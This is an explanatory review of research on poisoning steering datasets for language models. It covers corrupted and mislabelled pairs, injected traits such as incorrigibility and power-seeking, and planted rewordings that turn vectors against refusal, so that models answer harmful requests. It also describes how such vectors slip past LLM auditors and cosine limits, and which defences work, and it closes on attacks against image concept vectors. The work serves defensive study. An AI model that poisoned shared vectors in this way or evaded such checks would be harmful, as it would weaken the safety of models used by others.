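A change in a steering vector's direction or length matters only if it changes how the model behaves. Anderson and colleagues ran the main experiment testing this effect in March 2026. They corrupted up to 40% of the pairs in ordinary steering datasets, computed vectors from the corrupted datasets, and measured how well those vectors still steered three language models.

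### Models, behaviours and scores

Anderson and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral and OLMo 2. Most of the published analysis covers Llama, and the other two usually gave similar results. The six behaviours come from Anthropic's evaluation datasets: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive, and resisting correction (incorrigibility). The last dataset was originally about accepting correction, but they reversed it because the models already accept correction so readily that steering them further that way changes little.

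Each dataset has 1,000 pairs. The researchers used 800 to compute the vector and 200 to test it. They ran each level of corruption three times, corrupting a different selection of pairs each time.

The experiments used the layer that earlier work had chosen for each model and behaviour. The steering strength was set by testing the clean vector at strengths from −2 to 2 and keeping the largest one at which the score was still rising. Every level of corruption used that same strength, so these results count a shortened vector as damage, although a user who retuned the strength might never notice it.

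The main score uses logits, the numbers that a model assigns to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. For each test question, the score is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) defines this measure and argues that it probably follows changes in the activations more linearly than a probability does. The score can also detect damage that doesn't change which answer is more likely. If the difference falls from 4 to 1, the answer that shows the behaviour is still more likely, but its share of the two answers' combined probability drops from 98% to 73%.

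Anderson and colleagues average this score over the 200 test questions. They also report the share of questions on which the model prefers the answer that shows the behaviour. For a set of 100 questions, they remove the answer options, let the model write freely, and have GPT-4o-mini rate from 0 to 10 how strongly the behaviour appears.

### What the shift identity predicts

The shift identity treats the corrupted vector as a weighted average of the sound and bad pairs' differences, and so predicts the effect of each kind of corruption. The table assumes that the bad pairs' average difference is as long as the clean vector, except for random text, where it is zero. Each cell shows the projected norm as a share of the clean length, then the turn.

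| Corruption | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 90%, 0° | 80%, 0° | 70%, 0° | 60%, 0° |
| Mislabelling | 80%, 0° | 60%, 0° | 40%, 0° | 20%, 0° |
| Opposing trait (cosine similarity −0.67) | 83%, 5° | 67%, 13° | 50%, 24° | 33%, 42° |
| Unrelated trait (cosine similarity 0) | 90%, 6° | 80%, 14° | 70%, 23° | 60%, 34° |
| Similar trait (cosine similarity 0.80) | 98%, 4° | 96%, 7° | 94%, 11° | 92%, 15° |

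Anderson and colleagues publish their results as graphs, so readers can compare the order and general shape of the effects with the table, but not the individual numbers.

### Random text and swapped labels

The random strings matched the real examples in length. They had little effect on steering for most behaviours, even at 40% corruption. As predicted, the steering vector became shorter but its direction barely changed.

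Mislabelling did more harm, and above 20% it significantly weakened steering for most behaviours. Again the vector's direction hardly changed, so almost all of the damage came from its becoming shorter. At 30% mislabelling, the vector has 40% of its original length, so it needs 2.5 times the strength to have the same effect.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer et al., 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, describes a system that could make this correction. The system searches for the range of strengths over which the score rises steadily, then relabels the ends of that range as −1 and 1. For power-seeking in Llama 2, the range ran from about −0.6 to 0.5. If 30% of the pairs were mislabelled, the same range would run from −1.5 to 1.25 on the shortened vector. If the search extended that far, the system would steer almost exactly as before.

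The search scores each strength on the training data, which would contain the same errors. Retuning on this data should still work if the errors are random and affect fewer than half of the labels. For example, if a random 30% of the scored questions have their labels swapped, the average score at every strength shrinks to about 40% of its true value but still peaks at the same strength. However, the smaller scores are harder to distinguish from noise.

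Ogasawara and colleagues also propose setting an activation's position along the steering direction instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. In the basic version, full strength moves every activation to the average position of the positive examples. This wouldn't correct for mislabelling by itself. If the clean negative average is at −1 and the clean positive average is at 1, swapping 30% of the labels moves the positive average to 0.4, so full strength would move activations only to 0.4. In practice, they combine the method with the search for a usable range, which should correct the target. They tested neither technique on corrupted data.

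### Injecting an opposing trait

For coordinated corruption, Anderson and colleagues replaced some of one behaviour's pairs with pairs from another and measured both behaviours, for all 30 combinations of the six behaviours. This corruption had the strongest effect and was the only kind that systematically changed the vector's direction.

The expected pattern was clearest when the two behaviours opposed each other. The cosine similarity was −0.67 between the vectors for coordination and incorrigibility, and −0.57 between those for incorrigibility and power-seeking. Adding incorrigibility pairs to the coordination dataset, or power-seeking pairs to the incorrigibility dataset, weakened the intended behaviour and raised the score for the injected one.

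A higher score for the injected behaviour doesn't necessarily mean that the vector promotes it, however. The clean coordination vector points away from incorrigibility, so it suppresses it. If the two vectors are equally long and their cosine similarity is c, the corrupted vector's extent along the injected direction, as a share of that length, is

(1 − ε)c + ε

For c = −0.67, this is −0.67 with clean data, −0.34 at 20% corruption and zero at 40%. For c = −0.57, it reaches zero at 36%. Up to those levels, the bad pairs mostly remove suppression that the clean vector would have caused. A model steered this way could be more incorrigible than one steered with the clean vector, but no more so than the unsteered model.

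Unrelated traits may therefore be more useful to an attacker who wants to add a behaviour. When c = 0, replacing 20% of the pairs raises the injected trait from zero to 20% of its full strength in the vector, while the intended trait keeps 80% of its length. Anderson and colleagues warn that an injected behaviour may go unnoticed because the main one changes so little.

In one of the opposing cases, incorrigibility pairs weakened coordination in the larger models, Mistral and OLMo, much as they did in Llama, but raised the incorrigibility score only in Llama. Anderson and colleagues say such discrepancies are a minority and suggest that steering works over different ranges in different models.

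The models' starting points could also explain it. Mistral and OLMo accept correction especially readily without steering, and pushing them further in that direction barely changes their scores. If the two traits are related as they are in Llama, the formula predicts that the corrupted coordination vector points away from incorrigibility below 40% corruption and is neutral at 40%. The tested vectors would then push the larger models further toward accepting correction or not push them either way, so the injected pairs would change the vector with little effect on the score. Repeating the test with an unrelated trait, or with more than 40% corruption, would help distinguish these explanations.

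### Injecting a similar trait

Mixing similar behaviours had smaller and less consistent effects. The cosine similarity was 0.80 between coordination and power-seeking, and 0.77 between power-seeking and wealth-seeking. In several cases, mixing made the intended behaviour easier to steer, perhaps because examples of related traits helped the vector generalise. The score for the injected behaviour still shifted clearly.

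Corrupting the dataset can add only a little power-seeking here because the model already represents coordination and power-seeking in similar directions. A clean coordination vector pushes towards power-seeking 80% as hard as a power-seeking vector of the same length would. By the formula above, replacing 40% of the pairs raises this only to 88%, so most of the unwanted power-seeking would be there without an attacker.

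These similarities also appear in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where Ogasawara and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.87 between coordination and power-seeking, and 0.73 between power-seeking and wealth-seeking. They also found that similar traits can interfere when both vectors are added at once. With the coordination vector at full strength, adding the power-seeking vector at full strength reduced the coordination score to about half of its peak, and subtracting it reduced the score to about a fifth. Adding a similar vector can thus push a model past the range in which steering works. This may partly explain why similar pairs sometimes help and sometimes hurt in the corruption experiments, where the strength is already close to the top of that range.

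### Other measures and general knowledge

The share of preferred answers mostly agreed with the logit score but was somewhat noisier, because a question affects the share only when its preferred answer changes. GPT-4o-mini's ratings also broadly agreed but were noisier still. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to rate only the presence of the behaviour and not to penalise factual errors or unfinished responses, so its ratings provide little evidence about whether corrupted steering makes a model's writing worse.

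To check for wider damage, Anderson and colleagues tested the steered models on TinyMMLU, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. Corrupting the datasets had only a small effect on the scores. A test of 100 questions could miss a drop of a few points, but the shift identity would also lead us to expect a small effect. The corrupted vector is a weighted average of v and w, so it can't be longer than the longer of the two. If w comes from another ordinary steering dataset, the corrupted vector pushes the model no harder than usual.

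Direct edits to the stored activations don't have this limit and can make the vector much longer. Knowledge scores varied more in the preliminary test that used such edits, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that some of these vectors pushed activations outside the model's normal range.

### Which robust estimators helped

Anderson and colleagues also replaced the plain averages of the positive and negative examples with robust averages. The estimator by Lee and Valiant did best. The table compares its vector with the one computed from only the uncorrupted pairs, which a user with corrupted data could not compute.

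| Corruption | Steering with Lee–Valiant | Its vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | Matches the sound pairs' vector up to 30% | Recovers the length, except at 40% |
| Mislabelling | Nearly matches it, except at 40% | Recovers much of the length and leaves the direction about the same |
| Opposing trait | Close to it for both behaviours | Partly recovers direction and length |
| Similar trait | Inconsistent, but usually reduces the injected behaviour | Varies, and can move closer to the injected trait |

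It had almost no effect on steering when the data was uncorrupted, so it is a low-risk precaution for someone who doesn't know whether a dataset is corrupted.

Anderson and colleagues also tried the median of means, entropy scoring and trimming each coordinate separately, because Anderson and Phillips had found these estimators promising when there were fewer examples than dimensions. All did consistently worse than Lee–Valiant, and most gave almost the same results as the plain difference of means.

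The median of means should fail in this way if the bad pairs are spread evenly across the blocks. Its failure strengthens the suspicion that it did well in simulation because the bad examples were next to each other in the data.

Entropy scoring, the best method in the simulations, often flagged no outliers. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to activations that don't follow a Gaussian distribution and to having too few examples relative to the number of dimensions.

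Scale may be another cause. The method discards examples only when the variance in some direction exceeds a threshold, which is 13.1 for 800 examples in 4,096 dimensions. This threshold assumes that uncorrupted data have a variance of about 1 in every direction. If 20% of the examples belong to a group whose mean lies a distance g from the mean of the others, the separation adds 0.16g² to the variance along the line between the two means. The method would therefore react only if g were about 9 or more. In a layer with small activations, groups of real texts may never be that far from the rest, and the threshold would then be useless unless someone rescaled the data first.

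### How Lee–Valiant discards the wrong examples

Lee–Valiant drops the examples furthest from a rough centre, so it works as a defence only if the bad examples are the distant ones.

The rough centre lies between the two groups, at a distance of about εg from the inliers' mean and (1 − ε)g from the outliers' mean. An example's average squared distance from the centre is the squared distance of its group's mean plus the group's total variance. The outliers are therefore further out on average when

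(1 − 2ε)g² > total variance of the inliers − total variance of the outliers

Random text presumably lies far from real examples, so g is large and the condition holds easily. With mislabelled data, the wrong examples among the positives are ordinary negatives, so g is about the length of the steering vector. If positive and negative examples vary equally, the right-hand side is zero and the condition holds below 50% corruption. The margin is then the left-hand side, which falls from 0.8|v|² at 10% mislabelling to 0.2|v|² at 40%. This fits the weaker recovery at 40%.

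When two behaviours are alike, the gap g may be small, and the condition then fails if the intended behaviour's examples (the inliers) vary more than the injected ones (the outliers). Suppose the total variance is 100 for the inliers and 90 for the outliers, with g = 4 and 30% corruption. The average squared distance from the centre is then 101.4 for inliers and 97.8 for outliers, so the estimator mostly drops inliers. The outliers' average squared distance would be larger only if g exceeded 5.

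This appears to have happened when Anderson and colleagues mixed power-seeking pairs into the wealth-seeking dataset. The Lee–Valiant vector ended up closer to the power-seeking direction than the plain corrupted vector did, and they conclude that the estimator had treated inliers as outliers. In a hypothetical case with two equally long vectors whose cosine similarity is 0.77, replacing 30% of the pairs raises the corrupted vector's similarity to the injected direction from 0.77 to 0.88. If the estimator then discarded another 30% of the data, all of it inliers, the similarity would rise to 0.92.

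g depends on the topics and wording of the questions as well as the similarity of the steering vectors, so two datasets could have similar steering vectors and still be easy to tell apart. For each combination of behaviours, Anderson and colleagues therefore report the distance between the two groups' means divided by the square root of their combined variance. When this ratio is low, the groups overlap and distance is a poor way to identify the bad examples.

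### Paired differences and larger datasets

Anderson and colleagues also tried subtracting the activations within each pair and then taking a robust mean of the differences, to keep the estimators from splitting pairs. This did not consistently improve results and typically removed less of the outliers' effect.

A possible reason is that the subtraction removes information that identifies the bad pairs. Questions about resisting correction differ in topic and wording from questions about coordinating with other AIs. These differences help an estimator separate the two groups, but they largely cancel when the examples in each pair are subtracted, leaving only the difference between the traits.

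The published comparison of the two versions uses this combination of behaviours. Mislabelling could favour the paired version, because a swapped difference lies about 2|v| from the correct differences, while a swapped positive example lies only about |v| from the other positives.

More examples didn't solve the problem either. Anderson and colleagues repeated some tests with expanded datasets of 8,268 examples, using 8,068 to compute the vector. The results varied much less between runs, but corruption did about as much harm as before, and Lee–Valiant still repaired only part of it. The shift identity predicts that the harm would stay about the same, because the shift depends on the fraction of bad pairs, not their number. Lee–Valiant's partial repair shows that a lack of data isn't the only thing limiting the robust estimators.

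### How far the tolerance of 10 to 20% extends

Anderson and colleagues conclude that steering mostly withstands 10 to 20% corruption but can change dramatically beyond that. The shift identity has no threshold at 20%. Mislabelling shortens the vector steadily, and an opposing trait rotates it increasingly fast, by 5, 13, 24 and 42 degrees at the four corruption levels in the table. The effect on behaviour must therefore depend partly on how the model responds to a shorter or rotated vector.

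The preliminary test with edited activations showed that a steering vector can be rotated somewhat and still work. Steering weakened as the angle grew, but the three trials at each angle differed widely, and sometimes a rotated vector steered better than the original. Anderson and colleagues infer that steering works within a cone of directions around the clean vector. The identity predicts that coordinated corruption of 10 to 20% rotates the vector by 4 to 14 degrees, which could well fall within that cone.

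It is harder to explain why steering tolerates the loss of length, because mislabelling 20% of the examples should shorten the vector by 40%. If the score were proportional to length, the steering effect would also fall by 40%, which is more than a limited effect. The choice of strength probably explains the difference. Anderson and colleagues used a strength near the top of the curve, where the score usually levels off, so a somewhat shorter vector lowers the score only slightly. A developer who steers more gently, perhaps to protect the quality of the text, would be on the steeper part of the curve and could lose close to the full 40%. Retuning the strength would recover the loss if the developer noticed it.

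The choice of datasets also favours finding that steering tolerates corruption, because Anderson and colleagues deliberately chose behaviours that steer well, and many don't. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering moved 29% to 43% of test samples in the wrong direction, depending on the prompt type, even though the data were clean. For the six behaviours hardest to steer, about half of the samples moved in the wrong direction.

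Bad pairs also have more effect when the good pairs' differences are scattered. Suppose a typical difference is five times as long as the clean vector. If the bad pairs' differences are also that long and all point towards the same unrelated trait, 5% bad pairs turn the vector by 15 degrees. In the table above, the same turn takes slightly more than 20%. The reported tolerance therefore applies to behaviours with strong, consistent vectors and to bad pairs of about the same strength. For a behaviour with scattered differences, 5% could do as much damage as 20% did in these experiments.

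The injected pairs were a random sample from another behaviour's dataset. An attacker with access to the model could instead pick the pairs with the longest difference vectors, or those whose difference vectors align best with the direction they want to add. Anderson and colleagues didn't test this, nor did they optimise the wording of individual texts, as Aidakhmetov and colleagues later did.

### Follow-ups and open questions

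No independent group appears to have repeated the corruption experiments. A co-author's web page, *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face*, says the study was accepted to the Findings of EACL 2027, a computational linguistics conference. The page also lists three public datasets of about 1,000 pairs each, which contrast concise with verbose, positive with negative, and formal with informal answers. These could be used to test stylistic traits, which the original six behaviours don't cover. Anderson and colleagues have published their code, which accepts other datasets and by default compares only the plain mean with Lee–Valiant.

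In the closest independent experiment, Xenos and colleagues deliberately skewed the topics of their examples. Every example still showed the intended trait, so the experiment tests a different fault from the ones here.

Some of the original group have since worked on cleaning the data. *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face* reports that six simple features, such as negation, hedging and length, separate the correct from the incorrect answers in TruthfulQA with an AUROC of 0.715, without access to the questions. Removing the pairs that revealed the correct answer in this way left 476 of 790 pairs. A robust mean would probably not detect such pairs, because they make up a large part of the dataset and are not outliers.

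Nobody seems to have run these tests on models larger than 7 billion parameters. Llama differed from the two larger models in the incorrigibility case, so an injected behaviour may not show up equally in every model.

The experiments also measure only steering, not detection. A probe based on the same difference of means should withstand mislabelling better than steering at a fixed strength did, because shortening the vector doesn't change how it ranks texts. But coordinated corruption could change which texts a monitor flags, even at levels where steering still seems to work.

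## Small wording changes planted in shared steering datasets

In their experiments, Anderson and colleagues replaced or swapped whole pairs, so a person reading the dataset had a chance of spotting the bad ones. In June 2026, Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested a change much harder to see. They kept every pair and altered a few words in many of the texts. The resulting vectors still produced the intended trait, but they also made models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse.

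### How people share steering data and vectors

Instead of writing their own contrastive pairs, people can download pairs and compute a steering vector from them, or download a finished vector. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, hosts vectors for open models such as Llama 3 and Mistral Large. Users of llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, can apply a downloaded vector with a single option. The Python libraries repeng and steering-vectors compute and apply vectors, and the company Goodfire sells a form of steering as a service. Aidakhmetov and colleagues list these routes and say that this sharing is still small compared with the sharing of models.

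The tools do little to check the files they load. In October 2026, Yan, Wang and colleagues audited eight open-source steering tools, including the three above, in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*. None of the eight checks digital signatures, which show who published a file, or hashes, which show whether a file has changed. Four use file formats that can run code when loaded, so a malicious file could attack the computer as well as the model. All eight let a loaded vector alter activations at any layer, and none limits the size of the change.

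Signatures and hashes would stop someone from tampering with an honest publisher's file. They would also expose an altered copy of a well-known dataset, if the original's hash is public. But they can't help when the publisher planted the changes, because the file is what the publisher meant to release. Aidakhmetov and colleagues describe no real case of this, and all their evidence comes from experiments.

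### What the rewording study changed and measured

The attacker in the study has full access to an open model and publishes a bundle containing the texts, the vector, a recommended strength, and a certificate that lets the user confirm that the vector comes from the texts. The attacker can't alter the user's copy of the model or the prompts the user later gives it.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues built steering vectors for four harmless traits in each of two open models, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The traits were answering in Spanish, in French, in lowercase, and with bold text. Each of the eight datasets had 20 pairs. In each pair, the positive text was a prompt with an instruction to show the trait, and the negative text was the same prompt without the instruction.

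They left these instructions alone and changed at most five tokens in any text, making about 120 changes per dataset, or 4 to 6% of the tokens. At that limit, the changes must cover more than half of the 40 texts. Most of the new words were close in meaning to the old ones, such as "concise" for "short", though a few were odd, such as "receipt" for "recipe".

The changes were meant to turn the vector towards the direction that suppresses refusal (the reverse of the refusal direction). Aidakhmetov and colleagues computed this direction as the average activation on 128 harmless requests minus the average on 128 harmful ones. The clean vectors were almost perpendicular to it, with cosine similarities between −0.10 and 0.10. After the changes, the similarities were between 0.22 and 0.59.

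To measure the effect, they gave the steered models 100 harmful requests and had three other language models judge the answers by majority vote. With the altered vectors, the models complied with 20 to 55% of the requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with clean vectors at the same strength. With clean vectors, compliance stayed below 11% in seven of the eight cases. The exception was lowercase on Gemma, where compliance was 25% even with the clean vector. A user would probably have discarded that vector anyway, because only 14% of its harmless answers were in lowercase.

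These rates depend on a steering strength that the attacker recommends. For each case, Aidakhmetov and colleagues used whichever of the strengths 2, 3 and 4 did the most harm while the bundle still looked normal, so a user who tunes the strength themselves might see less harm. They also applied the vector only while the model processed the prompt. When they repeated two cases at lower strengths and steered throughout the answer, compliance still rose from 2% to 43% in one and from 6% to 40% in the other.

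The table shows four cases for which the paper gives the size of both changes.

| Model and trait | Strength | Rise in cosine similarity | Rise in compliance, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, bold text | 4 | 0.49 | 44 |
| Llama, lowercase | 2 | 0.47 | 51 |
| Gemma, bold text | 4 | 0.37 | 25 |
| Llama, Spanish | 3 | 0.35 | 19 |

A larger turn generally did more harm, but not consistently. The lowercase vector on Llama did the most harm at the lowest strength.

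That vector had a cosine similarity of 0.48, so the changes must have turned it by at least 28 degrees. According to the shift identity, an attacker who replaced whole pairs with equally long ones for an unrelated trait would need to replace about 35% of the dataset, or seven of the 20 pairs, to turn the vector that far. This is well above the 10 to 20% corruption that steering mostly tolerated in Anderson and colleagues' experiments.

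Aidakhmetov and colleagues also prove a limit on how far such changes can move a vector, assuming that activations respond smoothly to changes in the words. The limit grows with the number of changes per text but doesn't depend on the number of texts, which fits the earlier point that more data doesn't dilute coordinated edits.

### Why ordinary checks miss the change

Recomputing the vector from the published texts will not reveal the tampering. The attacker computed the vector correctly from altered texts, so anyone who repeats the computation gets the same faulty vector.

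Testing the vector on harmless prompts doesn't reveal the problem either. Models don't normally refuse harmless requests, so a push against refusal has almost no effect, while the part of the vector that carries the advertised trait still works. In six of the eight cases, the share of answers with the trait changed by less than 7 percentage points. In the other two it rose by 8 and 11 points, so the altered vector looked better than the clean one. The answers were also about as fluent as before.

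The vector's length is no more informative, since adding a moderate component at right angles to a vector lengthens it only slightly. In seven of the eight cases, the altered vector was between 0.96 and 1.20 times as long as the clean one. In the eighth, bold text on Llama, it was 1.78 times as long, mainly because the clean vector was unusually short. The user wouldn't notice this without the clean vector, which they wouldn't have, because the altered one was about as long as the other Llama vectors.

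Testing a vector on harmful requests, as Aidakhmetov and colleagues recommend, does reveal the danger. But it can't show whether anyone planted it, because vectors from ordinary data can fail the same test. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), Xiong, He and colleagues found that a vector for formatting answers as JSON, computed from harmless data, also made models easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues steered six models towards various traits and saw the success rate of jailbreaks rise by up to 57 percentage points or fall by up to 50. The cause hardly matters to the user, who needs to repair or discard a vector that fails either way.

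### Auditing the texts

Another option is to have a language model read the dataset. Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag any text that was harmful, resembled a jailbreak or showed signs of tampering.

| Texts | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 128 | 128 |
| Harmless requests | 128 | 0 |
| Original pair texts | 320 | 0 |
| Altered pair texts | 960 | 17 |

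The auditor made no mistakes on the requests but missed 98% of the altered texts. Most of the 17 flags were caused by accidental wording. Eleven came from versions of a single text, which originally asked for an explanation of a refrigerator for a 10-year-old. Some of the replacements for "refrigerator" made the text sound inappropriate for a child. An attacker could run the same audit before publishing and leave out whatever it flags.

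An auditor that reads each text separately can easily miss this kind of tampering, because the harm comes from how the texts together shift the average activation. Comparing the dataset word by word with a trusted original would find every change, but only if one exists.

### Projecting out the refusal direction

A user who knows which direction to protect can remove it from the vector:

v_safe = v − (v·r̂)r̂

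Here r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and the formula subtracts the part of the vector that lies along it. Reversing r̂ doesn't change the result, because the two minus signs cancel.

Suppose the first coordinate of a toy vector represents the advertised trait and the second represents refusal. The altered vector is (4, 2) and r̂ is (0, 1). Their dot product is 2, so the formula subtracts (0, 2) and leaves (4, 0), which contains only the advertised trait. The cosine similarity with the refusal direction falls from 0.45 to zero.

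Projecting r̂ out of a vector leaves √(1 − c²) of the vector's length, where c is its cosine similarity with r̂. Even the vector with the highest similarity in the study, 0.59, would keep 81% of its length, so it should still produce the advertised trait.

Projection lowered compliance with harmful requests by 9 to 51 percentage points and on average closed about 82% of the gap in compliance between the altered and clean vectors. In three of the eight cases, compliance fell to the clean vector's level or below. The share of harmless answers with the advertised trait changed by at most 9 points. Projection also had little effect on clean vectors, so a user can apply it without knowing whether the data are sound. It works for accidental faults too, as Xenos and colleagues found when they removed a known topic direction from a skewed vector.

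The test favoured the defence, though, because it removed the exact direction that the attack had targeted. A real defender would have to estimate that direction from other prompts and would get a slightly different one. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of c, projecting out the estimate leaves a share 1 − c² of the planted push, which is 19% when c is 0.9 and 75% when c is 0.5.

### An attacker who adapts to a cosine limit

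A user or a sharing site could reject any vector whose cosine similarity to the refusal direction is too negative, instead of repairing it. Li and colleagues' results support this use of the similarity, which in five of their six models explained at least 85% of the variation in how strongly different vectors affected one simple jailbreak. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, a vector whose similarity was 0.1 lower raised the jailbreak's success rate by about 12.5 percentage points more per unit of steering strength. In the smallest model, which has 3 billion parameters, the similarity did not predict a vector's effect on the jailbreak.

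An attacker who knows the limit can try to stay below it. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this for lowercase on Llama, the case with the largest rise in compliance. Without a limit, compliance was 55% with the altered vector, compared with about 4% with the clean one. When the attacker had to stay below a limit, compliance was about 6% at 0.10 and about 8% at 0.30, the loosest limit.

This is encouraging, but it is one case out of eight, and there are two reasons not to rely on it. First, the attack reached a similarity of only 0.21 under the limit of 0.30, so a better search might do more harm. Among the eight original vectors, even the one with the lowest similarity, 0.22, raised compliance by at least 19 points. Second, the limited attack still targeted the same direction, without trying other ways to weaken refusal.

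### Which direction to protect

There are probably other ways. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a cone of directions with several dimensions controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing hate speech or declining a request that lacks necessary information. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Removing the safety direction from the models' activations mostly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests in several other categories.

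Projection helps much less with ordinary vectors than with planted ones, which also suggests that the standard refusal direction is only part of the mechanism. When Li and colleagues applied the same formula to their vectors, the average effect on jailbreaks shrank by only 15 to 25% in most models. They suggest the reduction may be small because the vectors also affect safety through other directions, or because later layers rebuild the part that projection removed.

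Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore use an optimiser to search for a direction whose removal makes the steered model refuse harmful requests at least as often as the unsteered model does. Two constraints keep the intended trait close to its original strength and prevent extra refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded with vectors from ordinary data, averaged over three traits and seven settings (plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak).

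| Model | No steering | Ordinary vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

For the ordinary vectors, removing the standard refusal direction closed 13%, 45% and 15% of the gap between the steered and unsteered models, far less than the 82% for planted changes. This is most likely because the planted vectors caused harm mainly along the direction the attacker had chosen, which was the same one the defender removed. If an attack targeted a different direction, removing the refusal direction might close less of the gap, as it did for the ordinary vectors.

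The learned direction did much better, and the vectors kept 88 to 113% of their intended effect on average. Removing more directions did not clearly help. In one test on the smaller Qwen model, removing two directions instead of one made harmful requests slightly less successful but cut the intended effect by more than half. Li and Kasneci didn't try their method on planted data. It should in principle work there, since it relies on the model's behavior to evaluate a vector and doesn't require knowing what the attacker aimed at.

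Even so, the defender has to choose refusal as the behaviour to protect. Aidakhmetov and colleagues targeted only refusal, but the same arithmetic applies to other traits. An attacker could turn a dataset for French answers towards flattery, and removing the refusal direction would not undo that. A defender could project out a list of directions, which would shorten the wanted vector only slightly if those directions are nearly perpendicular to it. The vector would lose much more of its length if the traits are related. Anderson and colleagues' coordination and power-seeking vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.80, so removing the power-seeking direction would leave only 60% of the coordination vector's length.

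### Why robust means may not help

A robust mean estimator probably wouldn't work well against small wording changes, although it has the advantage that it can be used without knowing the attacker's target. This is an inference from theory, because nobody appears to have tested robust means against such changes.

Suppose the changes move every positive activation by the same vector a. The distances between the positive examples and their variance in every direction stay the same, so the changes don't make any example look like an outlier. Shifting the whole set by a moves the plain mean by a, and it moves the medians, the trimmed mean, the filter's estimate and the Lee–Valiant estimate by the same amount.

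Pittas and Pensia (2024) show in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* that if an attacker can move all the examples by a distance ρ in the same direction, no estimator can avoid an error proportional to ρ, and the plain mean already achieves this error. For Gaussian data, Chao and Dobriban (2023) prove a sharper result in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*. When every observation may move, no estimator has a smaller worst-case squared error than the plain mean, however large the permitted movement is.

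Real wording changes are uneven. Some texts have five changes and others may have none, so their activations move by different amounts, which gives a robust estimator some chance of separating the altered texts from the untouched ones. But most of the texts are altered, so an estimator that did separate them might well keep the altered texts and discard the rest.

The groups would also be hard to tell apart. For lowercase on Llama, the planted part of the vector is about 0.55 times as long as the clean vector v, or about 0.27|v| per text if the positive and negative texts contribute equally. If only 60% of the texts had changed, each of those would have to move by about 0.46|v| to produce the same average. This would add only about 0.05|v|² to the variance along the refusal direction. Ordinary topic differences among 20 prompts could easily hide that increase, and a variance test on so few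 examples can detect only a very large signal.

The worst-case theorems don't rule out that a robust mean could help in a particular dataset, and using one would do no great harm. Pittas and Pensia prove that many existing estimators, including the filter, still work when a few examples are arbitrary outliers and the rest have moved slightly, with an error equal to the usual robust error plus a term proportional to ρ. A user worried about both kinds of corruption could combine a robust mean, which limits the outliers' effect, with projection, which removes a known hidden direction.

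The missing experiment is simply to run the Lee–Valiant estimator on the altered datasets. Another useful test would be whether paraphrasing every downloaded text before computing the vector removes the hidden effect. The planted shift depends on the exact words, so an independent paraphrase might undo much of it while preserving the advertised trait.

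## Attacks on concept vectors in image models

Several years before Aidakhmetov and colleagues reworded steering datasets, researchers redirected a concept activation vector by slightly changing the images used to compute it. These vectors help explain what an image classifier relies on, such as whether it recognises zebras by their stripes. Such an attack falsifies the explanation without changing the classifier.

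### Concept activation vectors and their scores

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors, which are constructed in the same way as linear probes. To get a vector for "striped", a user collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. In some experiments, about 30 concept pictures from a search engine were enough. The user runs both sets through the image classifier, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary.

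The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra pictures for which moving the activation slightly towards the stripes concept would raise the classifier's "zebra" output. For each picture, the user computes the gradient, a vector that measures how strongly the "zebra" output responds to each number in the activation. The dot product of the gradient and the concept vector is the picture's sensitivity to stripes, which is positive if the output would rise.

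A toy case with four zebra pictures shows what happens to the score when the vector turns by 37 degrees.

| Picture | Gradient | Sensitivity, clean vector (1, 0) | Sensitivity, turned vector (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | (1, −2) | 1 | −0.4 |
| 4 | (1, −3) | 1 | −1 |

The score falls from 1 to 0.5, although the classifier and its gradients are unchanged. Shortening the vector would not change any of the signs, so an attacker who wants to change this score must change the vector's direction.

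Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, but it may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time. They accept a result only if the scores differ reliably from 0.5.

### Altered concept pictures

*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) is an early demonstration. The attacker can edit the concept pictures and has a copy of the classifier or a similar one. Brown and Kvinge altered sets of 40 concept pictures, changing each pixel's colour values by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. They then computed each vector 70 times, each time against a separate set of 50 random pictures.

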